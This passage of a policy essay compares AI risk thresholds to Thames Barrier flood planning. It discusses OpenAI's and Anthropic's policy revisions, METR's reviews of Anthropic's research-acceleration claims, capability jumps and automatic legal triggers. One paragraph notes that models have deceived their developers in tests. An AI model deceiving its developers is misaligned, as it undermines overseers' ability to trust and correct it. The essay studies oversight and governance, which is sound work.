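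Preparing to regulate is only the first stage. Governments prepare because they may one day regulate, and the heavier rules could cost companies a great deal. Winter and Bullock can answer that a frightened and ignorant government would regulate anyway, and do it worse. Preparation could save companies money compared with that outcome, but compared with a future in which governments never regulate, it looks like a first step towards large costs. Winter and Bullock also want governments to spend "almost unlimited" political capital, which other AI bills need too.

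Winter and Bullock take the danger of abuse seriously. They left wider emergency powers off their list partly because the American government, in its dispute with Anthropic, appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company. Their larger omission is that they don't propose conditions that would trigger regulation, though they mention rules that work this way. They would have governments act "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", and a reader of Bullock's article replied that the harder problem is deciding when that is. A plan for the Thames with the same gap would train the engineers and buy the land without saying how high the water must be before building starts.

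### How companies changed their promises

AI companies wrote down conditions and then revised them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that any adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions, a change Zarkesh criticised.

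A company can have good reasons to revise its policy. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that releasing early versions and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. A company might never publish a policy if it had to perfect it first, and it has to be able to change what it publishes to correct the mistakes of 2023.

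But the reason for a revision matters. The Thames planners moved their deadlines because they had learned more about tides and sea levels, whereas OpenAI's clause lets the company revise its plan in response to what competitors do. This has some logic, because holding back a dangerous capability achieves less once a rival is selling it. But if every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

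People can also change their idea of what is alarming without changing the written plan. In 2020, many researchers would probably have said that a model deceiving its developers was a reason to stop and investigate. Models have since done this in tests, and development has continued. Perhaps the early fears were exaggerated, or perhaps people got used to the behaviour because it arrived gradually. If a threshold is written down in advance, someone at least has to say which of these explanations applies.

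### The dispute over AI that speeds up research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, but it can be hard to tell whether a threshold has been met, as a dispute over this one shows. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and how badly people judge such things. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

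METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

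Five days later Anthropic said that it had met its threshold, in an amended filing for its planned share sale. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis, and including expected progress is sensible when safeguards take time to build. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than an expectation, and Anthropic's statement left open how much acceleration had already happened.

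The answer affects every other trigger. If progress at twice the speed means that a capability doubles every two months instead of every four, work on a safeguard that takes a year to prepare has to start when the capability is at one sixty-fourth of the danger level instead of one eighth.

Even people with good data can disagree about the answer. If half of a researcher's time goes on writing code and AI makes that half eight times faster, the same work takes

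0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56

of the time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast, not eight. Kwa, who works at METR, tried to infer the speed-up in research from Anthropic's figures on code, and noted that some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

### Sudden jumps

A new AI model can be far better than the last one, whereas the sea rises gradually. In the earlier example, the trigger is at 50 hours and the danger level is at 400 hours, so a model that scores 45 hours doesn't reach the trigger. If the next model is four times better, it scores 180 hours. At the usual rate of doubling, models would then reach the danger level in less than five months, but the safeguard would still take a year.

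Companies can reduce this problem by testing models during training, as both camps in the Asterisk essay recommend, and by pausing to test again if a model improves faster than expected. This works only if companies have a reason to pause. Winter and Bullock cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical, and point out that a company could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning and without breaking any law.

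### Making someone act

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise by publishing a new version of its policy, and a government can fail to act on a clear warning. People do sometimes keep public promises. Ball kept his promise to reconsider AI regulation once models could catch their own mistakes, but he didn't have to worry about competitors or find £20 billion.

One remedy is a law with an automatic trigger. A legislature could pass safeguards now that take effect, without another vote, when a model reaches a stated level. The law could also apply the safeguards by default unless the company shows that its model is below that level. Legislators may find such a law easier to accept before anyone knows which company it will affect. However, like other early rules, it may outlast the reasons for it.

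An automatic trigger also has to use the right measure. In the winter of 2013–14, storms pushed closures of the Thames Barrier past the limit of 50 for the first time, and the mayor of London called for a review (Carbon Brief, *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans*, 2014). The plan uses an average because a single year's count would have started a major construction programme after one stormy winter.

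Averages are much less suitable for AI. If a capability doubles every four months, its average over the past year is only 42% of its current level, so a trigger based on that average would go off about five months late. A trigger based on the latest test result would be faster but easier to set off by mistake. The sensible compromise is to let a single result start the steps that take little effort or are easy to reverse, such as extra testing and a delay of a few weeks, and to require confirmation before anything drastic.

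A company that stands to lose from a high number shouldn't be the only one to measure it. METR's reviews were less reassuring than Anthropic's own reports, which shows what an outside assessor can add, but they also show how much an assessor depends on the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, only some of which METR had seen through other work with the company. In November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a fair reason to hide the details, but a law could still give assessors a right to the data and let them publish the one figure that the trigger depends on.
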